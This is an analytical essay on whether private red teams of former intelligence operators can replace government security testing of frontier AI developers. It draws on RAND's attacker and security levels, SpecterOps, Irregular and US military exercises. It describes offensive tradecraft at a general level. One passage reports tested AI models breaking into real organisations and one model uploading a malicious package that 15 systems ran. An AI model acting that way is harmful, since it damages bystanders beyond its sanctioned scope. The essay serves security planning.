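# Private red teams of former intelligence operators as a substitute for government security testing

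## What a private red team would have to replace

A red team attacks an organisation with its consent, imitating a real adversary, to show where its defences fail. Some commercial security firms staff their red teams with people who used to break into computers for a state, such as former employees of military cyber units or of electronic espionage agencies like the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. A company that worries about a foreign intelligence service can hire such a firm to imitate one. Companies that develop advanced AI worry largely about theft of their models. They could also ask their own government to attack them and report back. How well a firm can substitute for a government agency depends on what the agency has that the firm would need to replace.

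### From agreed scope to final report

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Authorisation separates the work from crime. The hard part is matching the adversary's capabilities, which takes little if the adversary is a petty criminal but may be possible only for another state if the adversary is a state.

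Before testing starts, the client and the team agree in writing on objectives, such as reaching a particular server, and on rules of engagement, which set the targets, permitted methods, hours, contacts and stopping conditions. A few of the client's employees, called trusted agents, know about the test, but the people who defend the network normally do not.

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test that CISA, the US civilian agency for cyber defence, ran at the request of a critical-infrastructure organisation. The team began with no inside knowledge, studied the network and staff from public sources, and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran the malicious files, but a technical control stopped the attack. The team then got in through a web shell, a hidden page that lets an outsider run commands on a server, which was probably left over from earlier security testing.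 It told the organisation's trusted agents at once, since a real attacker could have used the same hole. About two weeks later it controlled a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to what, and went on to targets that the trusted agents had chosen. The defenders cut off much of the team's access over several weeks. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would only watch and report, so that the test could continue. The test took about three months.

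Many private tests skip the break-in. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), a testing firm's account of its own practice, recommends starting from an "assumed breach", in which the team begins with a foothold inside the network, because getting in can use up much of the contract without showing what an intruder could do next. The firm has a commercial interest in that argument, but two government tests support it. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) describes how CISA attacked two organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods. The water utility did better than the other organisation and contained the first intrusion quickly. But eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that when testing resumed from an assumed breach, weak identity and cloud settings still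 opened routes to privileged systems.

At the end, the client gets a report. According to SpecterOps, it contains a narrative of the attackers' path, the tools they used, a timestamped timeline, the traces defenders could have recognised them by, and the root causes.

A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise because it looks for weaknesses in a named system, usually without imitating a particular attacker or hiding from the defenders. SpecterOps leaves evasion out of its penetration tests to find flaws faster, but includes it in red teaming, where the client wants to know whether anyone would notice the attack and respond. According to the US government's control text, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a penetration test measures resistance only within set constraints of time, resources and skills. Red teams also work under constraints,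 but a state faces much looser ones.

### Why states want model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND, the US policy research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights attract thieves because they concentrate everything expensive about AI development in one set of files. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that theft also removes the safeguards, because the developer can no longer monitor use and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Nevo granted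 that newer models soon overtake a stolen one, which matters if the contest is economic but much less if the stolen model can already help someone do something terrible.

States have a further motive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for a non-profit task force of engineers from AI developers, data-centre operators and government, is mainly concerned with a developer close to automating AI research. The developer's best model would then earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving customers, and a rival state would have strong reasons to take it or to stop others from having it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case about China, which could get round US export controls on chips by compressing a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones. This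 is an opinion piece that argues from motive. It cites breaches at AI developers that exposed design details and trade secrets, but mentions no stolen weights.

### RAND's two scales

RAND defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe how strong an attacker is. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level should stop attackers at the operational capacity level with the same number.

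| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 likely stops most |
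| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

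The wording gets weaker at the bottom of the table because the top security levels are less settled. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues want to make it reachable by 2028 or 2029. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but split over the top ones. Some thought SL3 would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Despite this disagreement, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales unchanged and applies them to research know-how.

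A firm that puts ten people on a contract for three months matches OC3 in headcount and time, though practitioners disagree about whether former agency staff can raise a commercial team to OC5. RAND's benchmarks include mandatory external reviews as early as SL2, an "elite external team" with substantial funding and access to design and code at SL3, and testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies at SL4. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, is chief executive of Irregular, a private testing firm, according to its *Securing AI Model Weights* page. A supplier of such tests therefore helped write the benchmarks, although RAND also interviewed about thirty experts, including six government security specialists.

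### What an agency has, and what can leave with its staff

An agency's offensive capability has five parts: secret exploits, long-standing access to networks and supply chains, human agents and physical entry, people and time, and working methods. A firm that hires a former officer gets only some of these.

A private red team would need its own stock of exploits, because the law protects the government's as secrets and officers who resign must leave them behind, though they keep the skill of finding new flaws. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and for which no fix exists. RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a well-funded firm could buy one or look for its own, but fifty would be harder to get. The number matters because monitoring software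 and a second line of defence may catch an attacker with two zero-days, while an attacker with fifty can break the monitoring as well. States can use the law to build such a stock. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Exploits can also stay useful for years, since a 2017 RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its detection by an outsider. Once a state has paid for an exploit, using it again costs little, so market prices are a poor guide to what an attack costs a state.

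Access is harder for operators to take with them when they leave. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers hid a back door in a software company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers then picked more than 200 of them to exploit, undetected for about 14 months. RAND cites press reports that US agencies planned to place millions of physical and digital implants in other people's equipment. An operator who resigns can't take any of this access along, because the implants communicate with the agency. A private team can't build its own either, because a client can consent to an attack on its own systems but not on its suppliers'.

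States also recruit people. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired by the target, alongside physical break-ins and devices such as a $180 USB cable that lets a stranger control a computer remotely. Nevo calculates that if a developer lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure of each one's loyalty, the chance that all 50 stay honest is about 36 percent (0.98 to the power of 50), assuming their loyalties are independent. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, but they were judging the theft of know-how, which an employee can give away in a conversation, whereas a thief of weights must still move terabytes of data. Former case officers can still persuade people and former entry specialists can still open doors, and both can practise on a consenting client. But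 the agency keeps its recruited agents and its legal cover, and no contract with an employer makes it lawful to extort the staff.

The fourth part is people and time. A developer who hires a former operator gets one person from an operation that may employ a thousand. In 2023, CISA spent about eight months on a test in which its team imitated a sophisticated state attacker, including three months working with the defenders. An OC5 operation runs for years. Here, at least, a developer could close some of the gap by paying for a larger team and a longer contract.

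Working methods are the easiest thing for former operators to bring to a private team. They include how to choose a way in, how to avoid detection, and how to combine several modest weaknesses into one serious breach, a creative skill that RAND says its list of attack techniques does not capture. The SolarWinds malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before it contacted its operators, and people directed each of the 200-odd intrusions by hand. Someone who has worked that way can do so again for a private employer, within the secrecy duties that continue after they leave government. But their knowledge becomes dated, since a tester who left an agency five years ago knows how it worked then.

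An assumed breach can replace some of the capabilities that former operators leave behind at their agencies. If the client gives the team an employee's laptop and password, the team doesn't need a zero-day or a bribed insider to get them. RAND wants defenders to assume a breach from SL3 upwards, on the premise that attackers will have access nobody expected. This kind of test shows the client how far an intruder could get, but not how hard it would be to get in. The result also depends on choosing a realistic foothold, and a former officer's judgement is useful for that even without the agency's tools.

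### Why developers hesitate to invite an agency

A government team could bring all five parts to a test, but a developer still has reasons to hesitate. The agency may keep what it learns about the developer's systems. It may withhold its best methods to avoid exposing them to a company. It may also want to exploit the same software, which would give it a reason not to report a flaw it finds. The history RAND collects makes these fears reasonable. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or hold it back for use. The NSA reportedly knew of the flaw behind the EternalBlue exploit for years before the public did. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products. In the 1970s, by contrast, the NSA used a secret code-breaking technique to strengthen a US encryption standard, but it did not tell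 the public, so users had no way to check the better protection they got. A developer that declines all government help may not reach SL5, since RAND expects that to require assistance from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be enough.

A developer considering a private firm instead of an agency therefore has to settle three questions. The first is how close the team can come to an agency's capability without classified tools, meaning the exploits, implants and access methods that a government keeps secret by law. The second is what security clearances the testers need, if any, and what legal protection they have while they break in. The third is whether hiring a firm removes the doubts about trusting the agency or moves them to a company whose staff used to work there.

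## The firms that frontier AI developers hire to attack them

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says that a private firm, SpecterOps, runs simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments at the company's request. Those are roughly the accounts and laptops that employees use, the rented servers, and the systems that serve customers. SpecterOps recommends starting tests from an assumed breach. A thief who started with one employee's password might have to move between these environments to reach model weights, so testing all three fits the threat. OpenAI calls the assessments continuous, which suggests that the testers keep coming back instead of visiting once a year. It doesn't say how many testers there are, how many weeks they work, or whether the weights are among their targets.

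### SpecterOps and its staff

Raphael Mudge, David McGuire and Jason Frank founded SpecterOps in 2017. Mudge had created Cobalt Strike, a program for running simulated attacks. SpecterOps (2017) also listed among its staff the creators of BloodHound, which maps the chains of permissions that lead from an ordinary account to a powerful one. McGuire, the chief executive, is the firm's clearest link to government. He was a senior technical lead of the NSA's red team, according to SpecterOps' *David McGuire*. ITPro's *Jared Atkinson* notes that the chief technology officer worked on security for the US Air Force and private companies. An IQPC profile describes the firm's professional backgrounds as "rooted in the U.S. intelligence community".

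McGuire's old job is relevant because it was red-team work, which is what OpenAI is buying. It doesn't show that McGuire ever used the NSA's tools for spying abroad, and it ended before 2017, so any inside knowledge of the agency is at least nine years old. These biographies also cover only executives. SpecterOps has not said who works on OpenAI's systems or where those people served.

SpecterOps has been more open about the weaknesses it looks for. It gave examples when it joined an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with strong hacking skills (SpecterOps, 2026). A developer's account may carry permissions that expose the secret keys a company uses to build its software. A program for managing employees' computers may let whoever controls it run code on an administrator's laptop. Each permission looks reasonable alone but becomes dangerous when chained with others.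 Finding such chains takes skill and patience but no classified tools, so a private team should come closest to matching an agency in this part of a state attack.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor SpecterOps' *Services & Tradecraft*, which calls the firm "red team of record for multiple frontier AI companies," gives any test results. There is a good reason to withhold them, since a list of ways into OpenAI would help the next attacker. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether the testers ever reached the weights, how long it took them, or whether the defenders noticed.

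The two companies have other business together. According to OpenAI's 2025 post, they were producing training material to improve the security skills of OpenAI's models. In June 2026 SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had become a partner in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives security firms advanced models to use in their services. Two months later SpecterOps hosted a panel with OpenAI's cyber lead at the Black Hat security conference, which CyberWire recorded as *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI is therefore SpecterOps' client, its supplier and something like a marketing partner. I know of no sign that the testers have softened a finding, but a firm this close to one client has a reason not to embarrass it.

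### Tests of a company and tests of a model

In AI, "red teaming" often means testing a model rather than breaking into the company that made it. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that people in the field had begun to use the term for evaluations of what a model can do. ControlPlane's *OpenAI*, for example, describes an outside firm's adversarial testing of GPT-4o and other OpenAI models and products. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done work that falls between the two. According to OpenAI, the centre looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. Such holes could harm customers, but looking for them doesn't show whether a spy could get into OpenAI's network and copy the weights.

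Most public information about Irregular, the testing firm formerly called Pattern Labs, also concerns models. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reported in September 2025 that the firm had 25 employees, most of them in Israel, and that its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government. Its tests put a model in a simulated network to see, for instance, whether it can get past antivirus software or carry out an attack by itself. Of the firm's co-founders, Dan Lahav came from AI research at IBM and Omer Nevo from Google Research, and Calcalist does not mention either of them working for an intelligence service. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* claims "nation-state cyber security expertise" without naming a state or an agency.

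Irregular also sells attacks on infrastructure. The conflict-of-interest statement in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists red-teaming and security assessment among Irregular's services to AI developers and governments, but names no client for them and gives no results.

Irregular's model tests went wrong in May 2026, when models from four developers broke into the systems of real organisations. The engineers had invented a company name for the simulated target, and Calcalist reported that the name matched a real internet domain. The test machines also had live internet access, although the models' instructions described a closed simulation. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. One of these models uploaded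 a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular told the developers about the break-ins in late July. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google then disclosed them separately over seven weeks.

The incidents raise a question of trust but reveal little about how well Irregular could imitate a state, because nobody was attacking the developers in these tests. One supplier's mistake affected four competing clients and several bystanders, and in August Irregular would not tell Martin whether any other client had been affected.

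Published commentary on developers' written policies is mostly about defences rather than what the policies require of outside red teams. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's 2025 framework committed the company to no concrete security measures. RAND's benchmarks call for an elite external team only from SL3. Gekker and colleagues add that DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing, which keeps weights protected inside the chip while a model runs, for its highest-risk models, but this does not oblige the company to let outsiders attack it. Neither account establishes what Google or Anthropic now requires of an outside red team. OpenAI's case also shows that policy is a poor guide to practice, since SpecterOps was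 already attacking its systems in March 2025.

### How far up RAND's scale a private team reaches

Gekker and colleagues write that developers can generally buy red-teaming that covers OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. They think no commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 operation, so passing a commercial test gives little assurance against one. They base this on the difference in resources and don't report any trial that compared private teams with an agency.

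A rough count of labour supports them on OC5 but raises a doubt about OC4. If RAND's OC5 operation of 1,000 people lasts only two years, it takes 2,000 person-years. If a developer hires six testers for twelve weeks, an illustrative figure not taken from any known contract, they work 72 person-weeks, or about 1.4 person-years. The state therefore puts in roughly 1,400 times as much work.

| Operation | People and time | Person-years |
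|---|---|---|
| Illustrative private test | 6 people, 12 weeks | 1.4 |
| The same team, employed all year | 6 people, 1 year | 6 |
| OC3 | 10 people, taken here as 3 months | 2.5 |
| OC4 | 100 people, 1 year | 100 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, taken here as 2 years | 2,000 |

The private test is in the same range as an OC3 operation but about one-seventieth the size of an OC4 operation. Even a team that worked all year would do only 6 percent of the work of an OC4 operation, and OpenAI's word "continuous" might imply a team like that. If private teams cover some OC4 attackers, they must make up the difference with skill or help from the client. Closing the gap with money alone would be expensive, since RAND's upper budget for OC5 is $1 billion, or $500,000 for each of the 2,000 person-years.

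Comparing person-years exaggerates the gap in one respect, because many of the state's 1,000 people presumably spend their time finding software flaws, building equipment and learning how the target works, which the client already knows. AI models may also let a small team do more in its twelve weeks.

### What a head start recovers

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a client can give testers some of what a state would spend years acquiring. The testers might start with a description of the security system and credentials they are assumed to have stolen. They might also get three "cards", each of which lets them declare a difficult system overcome, as if they had used a zero-day on it. If they then reach the weights, the client can't object that a real attacker would lack these advantages, because it granted them on the assumption that a capable state would have them.

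| Head start | What it replaces | What the test then leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's laptop and password | Phishing, bribery or a planted employee | Whether staff would resist or report the approach |
| Design documents and source code | Months of reverse engineering | Whether anyone would notice a spy collecting them |
| A zero-day card | Finding or buying an exploit | Whether the exploit would work and what traces it would leave |
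| Entry to a data centre | A break-in or a corrupt contractor | Whether guards, locks and alarms would stop it |

A head start also makes a failed attack more informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its network contains a usable route to the weights. It hires a team that would find such a route 40 percent of the time, and the team finds nothing. The chance that a route exists falls to about 38 percent (0.3 divided by 0.8). If a head start raises the team's success rate to 90 percent and the team still finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 percent (0.05 divided by 0.55).

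That calculation works only for routes the team could recognise. An OC5 attacker may have techniques that neither the developer nor the team has heard of, so the developer can't give them to the team. If a route depends on such a technique, the team's chance of success is close to zero with or without the laptop, and the developer learns almost nothing from the team's failure.

The testers' incentives can also undermine the test. Nevo has heard organisations say that their red teams always get in but that the defenders always detect them. A spy has a strong reason to stay hidden, but a firm that earns its reputation by getting in has little reason to spend its limited time on stealth. Nevo would tie part of the testers' pay to success and keep the security team from learning about the test in advance.

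### Specifications written partly by a supplier

Gekker and colleagues want to turn such advice into written specifications for each level of attacker. Each would set the person-years of expert work, the budget and the permitted methods, including malware, deception of employees and physical entry. For OC5, the specification would require head starts much like Nevo's, chosen using realistic intelligence about what states can do. It would also cover targets that ordinary red teams may overlook, such as systems that store training data and partly trained models. The client would have to fix what the testers found, perhaps within two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, and then let the testers try again.

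The proposal addresses a real weakness, because a company can now buy a short, tightly restricted test and call it red-teaming. But three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, and two of them, Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the firm and hold shares in it. They disclose that the recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services and that its researchers helped design the interviews and the expert workshop behind the paper. RAND gave its peer reviewers the disclosure and asked them to look for bias. Red-team specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness in the workshop and follow-up scoring, but were not among the ten most important priorities.

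The conflict of interest weakens some of the paper's claims more than others. A testing firm gains little by admitting that commercial tests give scant assurance against the strongest states, so that admission is fairly credible. It would gain a good deal from the conclusion that developers should buy longer and more expensive tests. Irregular's influence also extends beyond this paper. Lahav co-wrote RAND's security levels, and Thiergart and colleagues thank Omer Nevo and Gil Gekker for contributions to their draft SL5 standard. It would be better for buyers if someone without a stake in the market wrote the final specifications.

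### Whether agencies should do the work instead

Sella Nevo, who also co-wrote the Gekker paper, would have the government do this testing. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. The teams would use zero-days, physical intrusion and deception, along with state techniques "that commercial penetration testing cannot replicate". Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly.

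The comparison is a little unfair to private firms because it leaves out their red teams. Nevo doesn't say which techniques only a state could use, perhaps because they are secret. The argument is strongest for large stocks of exploits and for methods unknown to the public, which no head start can provide.

Agencies would also face the labour problem. They would need 8,000 people to put 2,000 person-years into a three-month exercise. Even with their own tools and access, they would probably need credentials and inside knowledge from the developer to finish in that time. And the plan works only if they are willing to risk exposing their best methods inside a private company four times a year.

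*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that intelligence agencies attack a developer's infrastructure while private firms such as Gray Swan AI and Trail of Bits attack its models. The tests are meant to address tampering, such as training a model to insert flaws into the code it writes. An attacker usually has to break into the developer's infrastructure and then corrupt the model. Ordinary red teams can break in but seldom understand machine learning, while specialists in attacking models may lack a state's operational skills. The private teams would start with access already granted and work on copies, since corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. They would have every advantage in early rounds, and later rounds would remove those advantages to show how much defence is enough.

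The division makes sense for tampering but helps less with theft. A thief who reaches the weights only has to copy them, so nearly all the difficulty lies in getting through the infrastructure, and this plan reserves infrastructure testing for agencies. A developer that hired a private firm to keep agencies out of its network would still have to let one in. Separate exercises could also miss weaknesses where one team's work ends and the other's begins. Gekker and colleagues want teams that combine both kinds of expertise. SpecterOps already offers tests of infrastructure and AI systems together, but it is hard to judge how well it does either without published results.

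Banerjee and Aarne cite Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise, as a precedent for government-led testing. But its NSA team exposed serious weaknesses using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. Skilled people with permission to attack did not need the agency's classified tools, at least against the defences of 1997.

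## Military red teams in the United States since 1997

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, use exercises called Eligible Receiver to test how the military handles a crisis. Eligible Receiver 97, which ran from 9 to 13 June 1997, was the first large one about an attack on information networks. The defenders had no notice. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, pieces the scenario together from declassified documents. In it, North Korea, Iran and Cuba attack American networks to force a change in US policy towards them. An NSA red team played the attackers, and a defending blue team from several government departments had to recommend responses.

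### What the NSA team attacked

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified briefing *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, the team only simulated the part of its attack aimed at power and telephone systems in eight cities and on the island of Oahu. The planners used public sources to find weaknesses in real equipment, but nobody touched the power grid. In *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack*, Ellis (1998) reports how the NSA official Ellie Padgett explained the telephone attack to a congressional audience. People would read in an internet message that the 911 emergency number had a problem, and many would call it to check, which would overload it.

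The team carried out a real attack on military networks. Its priority targets were the National Military Command Center, the Defense Logistics Agency and four of the commands that run US forces, including Pacific Command. The team planned to break in, change and delete data, interrupt email and disrupt telephone service. Martelle also found signs of a physical phase, in which participants posing as North Korean special forces hijacked a real ship at sea.

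All the computer attacks used "commonly available 'hacker' tools", according to the briefing. In his written testimony, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, NSA director Minihan (1998) concluded from the exercise that fewer than thirty people with little money could do considerable damage to poorly defended systems. Thirty is more than the ten people in RAND's OC3 team but far fewer than the hundred in an OC4 operation. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said in the exercise's after-action video that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that the team had used only about 30 percent of what it could have.

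The most striking claims come from weaker sources. SC Magazine repeats the journalist Fred Kaplan's account that the team entered the National Military Command Center on the first day, and that many systems had very simple passwords or required no login at all. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* states that the team gained full control of more than 35 government networks under rules that barred zero-days, but the declassified briefing contains no such count. The magazine also places the CIA, the FBI and the State Department on the red team, while Martelle describes an NSA team facing an interagency defence. The briefing lists those agencies as participants but does not assign them to a side.

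The NSA did pass on what it found. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of Joint Chiefs slides from the weeks after the exercise, records that the agency had given 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which looks after military networks, and expected to finish compiling the rest by 1 August. The slides also list technical briefings and assistance visits to the targeted commands between 23 June and 3 July. This quick and fairly complete handover is evidence against the fear that an agency will withhold its findings. But the NSA and its targets all belonged to the Department of Defense and had the same interest in fixing the flaws, so a private company could not assume the same treatment.

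### How much the exercise proves about current networks

Eligible Receiver showed that the networks of 1997 were weak. It is much poorer evidence of the NSA team's ability, because far less capable people were breaking into the same kind of system.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998), the record of a hearing on Eligible Receiver, gives figures from George Tenet, then director of the CIA, on 38,000 test attacks that a Defense Department organisation launched on the department's own systems in 1995. Of these attacks, 65 percent succeeded and 63 percent went undetected. In February 1998, eight months after Eligible Receiver, intruders broke into military computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Officials considered whether a foreign power was preparing an attack to coincide with US operations in the Gulf. The FBI traced the intrusions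 to two 16-year-old boys in California, possibly with a mentor abroad.

If both an NSA team and a pair of teenagers can break into a department's computers, we can't tell from a successful break-in how much better the NSA team was, or what it would have achieved with the agency's secret exploits. Minihan told the senators that the exercise was not a "full-scale, state-of-the-art" campaign, and that a sophisticated adversary could bring better tools and more time. He meant to alarm them about real adversaries, but the exercise's limits also restrict what anyone can conclude from it about doing without classified tools.

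Better evidence comes from eighteen years later. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is an office that judges whether military systems work under realistic conditions. *Cybersecurity*, its review for fiscal 2015, describes an exercise in which a network's defences initially stopped a red team. The team was using exploits from public sources, as in 1997, and these were no longer enough on that network. Intelligence analysts thought the adversary the team was imitating had better exploits, so DOT&E brought in two developers of advanced tools, and with their help the team got through.

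According to the same review, however, most of the red teams' access that year came through software already on the networks, which is harder for defenders to spot than malware. The recurring weaknesses were badly managed passwords and other credentials, misconfigured systems, missing patches, and excessive trust between connected systems. A skilled private team can look for all of these with public tools.

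A developer with ordinary corporate defences would probably learn a great deal from a red team equipped like the one in 1997. But a developer that patches quickly, separates its networks and lets only approved programs run has closed many of the routes such a team would use. In fiscal 2015 DOT&E found that layered defences forced red teams to spend more time and use more advanced capabilities. The testers' own tools therefore matter more as defences improve, which is a problem for a company that wants to reach RAND's highest security levels without government help.

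### How the military certifies its teams

After Eligible Receiver, the military set up its first joint command for defending networks, which eventually grew into US Cyber Command. Red-team testing also became routine. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, the review for fiscal 2016, lists sixteen cyber teams that supported that year's tests, seven from the Air Force and the rest from the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the NSA and DISA.

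A military red team needs official approval before it can attack live networks. The NSA evaluates and certifies the team, and Cyber Command accredits it to work across the Defense Department's networks. This is partly for safety, because the team must be able to move through systems used for real operations without damaging them or leaving them open to someone else. Each test also needs rules of engagement, which the military calls ground rules.

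Certification therefore gives some assurance about a team's competence and conduct, but it doesn't show that the team can match a particular state. DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2015 that the tools and skills of the department's red teams were "not keeping pace with state-of-the-art, nation-state threats". A year later it recommended that the services upgrade their certified teams so they could portray such adversaries. An AI developer assessing a similar certificate, from a government or a private body, should ask which attackers the holder has shown it can imitate.

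### Too little time, too few tools and tame rules

Many of the military's tests were short events attached to exercises. A state attacker can wait months for a mistake, but a team with a week has to find one that already exists. Pacific Command therefore approved year-round red-team activity in fiscal 2015. It did so under a standing set of ground rules, because writing separate rules for every event, network and team had been delaying tests. Outside any formal exercise, the long-running team found an important vulnerability in networks that supported the command. It gave the technical details to the people in charge, worked on a solution with them, and later confirmed that the vulnerability was fixed.

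By fiscal 2016, DOT&E reported that such long-running teams had found serious vulnerabilities that more than ten years of shorter, less realistic exercises had missed. This is among the most useful findings in the series for anyone buying a private test, because the short exercises had presumably given some reassurance while those vulnerabilities remained. DOT&E doesn't separate the effect of extra time from that of looser rules and standing access, so the finding supports the combination of all three rather than extra time alone.

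DOT&E found that red teams had trouble getting advanced tools through normal government purchasing, so money alone doesn't solve the tool problem. The teams also had so many tests to run that their operators had little time to learn new tools or practise on unusual systems. The office's response was a scheme in which makers of advanced tools help plan and carry out attacks. The two developers who helped in the fiscal 2015 exercise were part of it. A government red team therefore has the government's best tools only if someone decides to lend them.

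The rules have been disputed for years. In fiscal 2015, commanders seldom let red teams attack as fully as an advanced adversary would in a war, because they had many other things to practise in the same exercise and feared that a serious cyberattack would distract from them or stop them. DOT&E thought this made training conditions unrealistically easy. It accepted that safety could justify limits, and suggested that teams might only be able to carry out some attacks in full on ranges, which are separate networks built for practice.

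These restrictions matter less for a test of weight theft than for a test of a military mission. The military wants to know whether it can keep fighting while its networks fail, and it can't find out if testers aren't allowed to break anything. A thief of model weights wants the systems to keep running normally, so a private team can imitate most of the theft without shutting down any servers. The client can also make the rules as loose as its lawyers and engineers will tolerate, and a developer can pay for year-round testing, as OpenAI appears to. A private client can therefore avoid the military's shortfalls in time and rules more easily than its shortfall in tools, since no agency is obliged to lend it any.

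DOT&E has a stake in these findings, because its job is to press for more realistic testing and a finding that red teams are short of resources supports its case. Its unclassified reviews also leave out most of the detail behind its judgements. Still, two specific cases would be hard to explain if the teams had been as capable as the states they were imitating: the exercise in which a team got stuck and needed outside tools, and the vulnerability at Pacific Command that earlier testing had missed.

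### The operators who left

The fourth shortage is of people. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E reported that the department had "an enviable share of master-level operators" seven years earlier, but that a significant number had since taken private jobs, often for higher pay and a more relaxed workplace. Over the same period, demand for red teams inside the department had more than doubled, and Congress had just added a requirement for cybersecurity assessments of all major defence programmes.

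As operators left and the number of tests grew, those who remained had less time for training, so the teams fell further behind the attackers they were supposed to imitate. The shortage of operators also delayed some tests and weakened the red teams in some exercises.

This is the best official support for the claim that private firms can offer government-grade skill, but DOT&E doesn't give the number of departures or name the employers in its public reviews. Some who left for industry may have gone into defence, management or software development instead of red-teaming. According to the fiscal 2015 review, the Cyber Mission Force, Cyber Command's own operational teams, was also hiring red-team members away, so others never left government. David McGuire of SpecterOps fits the pattern, but one career doesn't show how common the move was.

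These people had spent their time attacking US military networks under exercise rules, often with tools that DOT&E considered second-rate. That work was excellent preparation for running a red team at a company, but it didn't give them experience of spying abroad with classified exploits.

Private firms can also weaken the government's ability to test anything, including AI developers, by hiring its skilled operators. If a firm hires five of the best operators from a military team, they work for the firm's clients instead of the military. The government can hire them back under contract, but then it is also paying for a private red team.

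### The record since fiscal 2018

Red teams found military networks harder to breach in fiscal 2018, according to *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019). DOT&E called the improvement encouraging but estimated that defences were not improving faster than potential adversaries' capabilities.

This result is hard to interpret because a network becomes harder for a red team to enter if its defences improve or if the red team gets worse, and DOT&E had spent the previous few years describing teams that were losing experienced staff. Both could have been happening, and the red teams' failure rate alone couldn't have shown whether defences had improved. But DOT&E had independent evidence that they had, such as faster patching and better handling of passwords, so the result probably wasn't all due to weaker teams.

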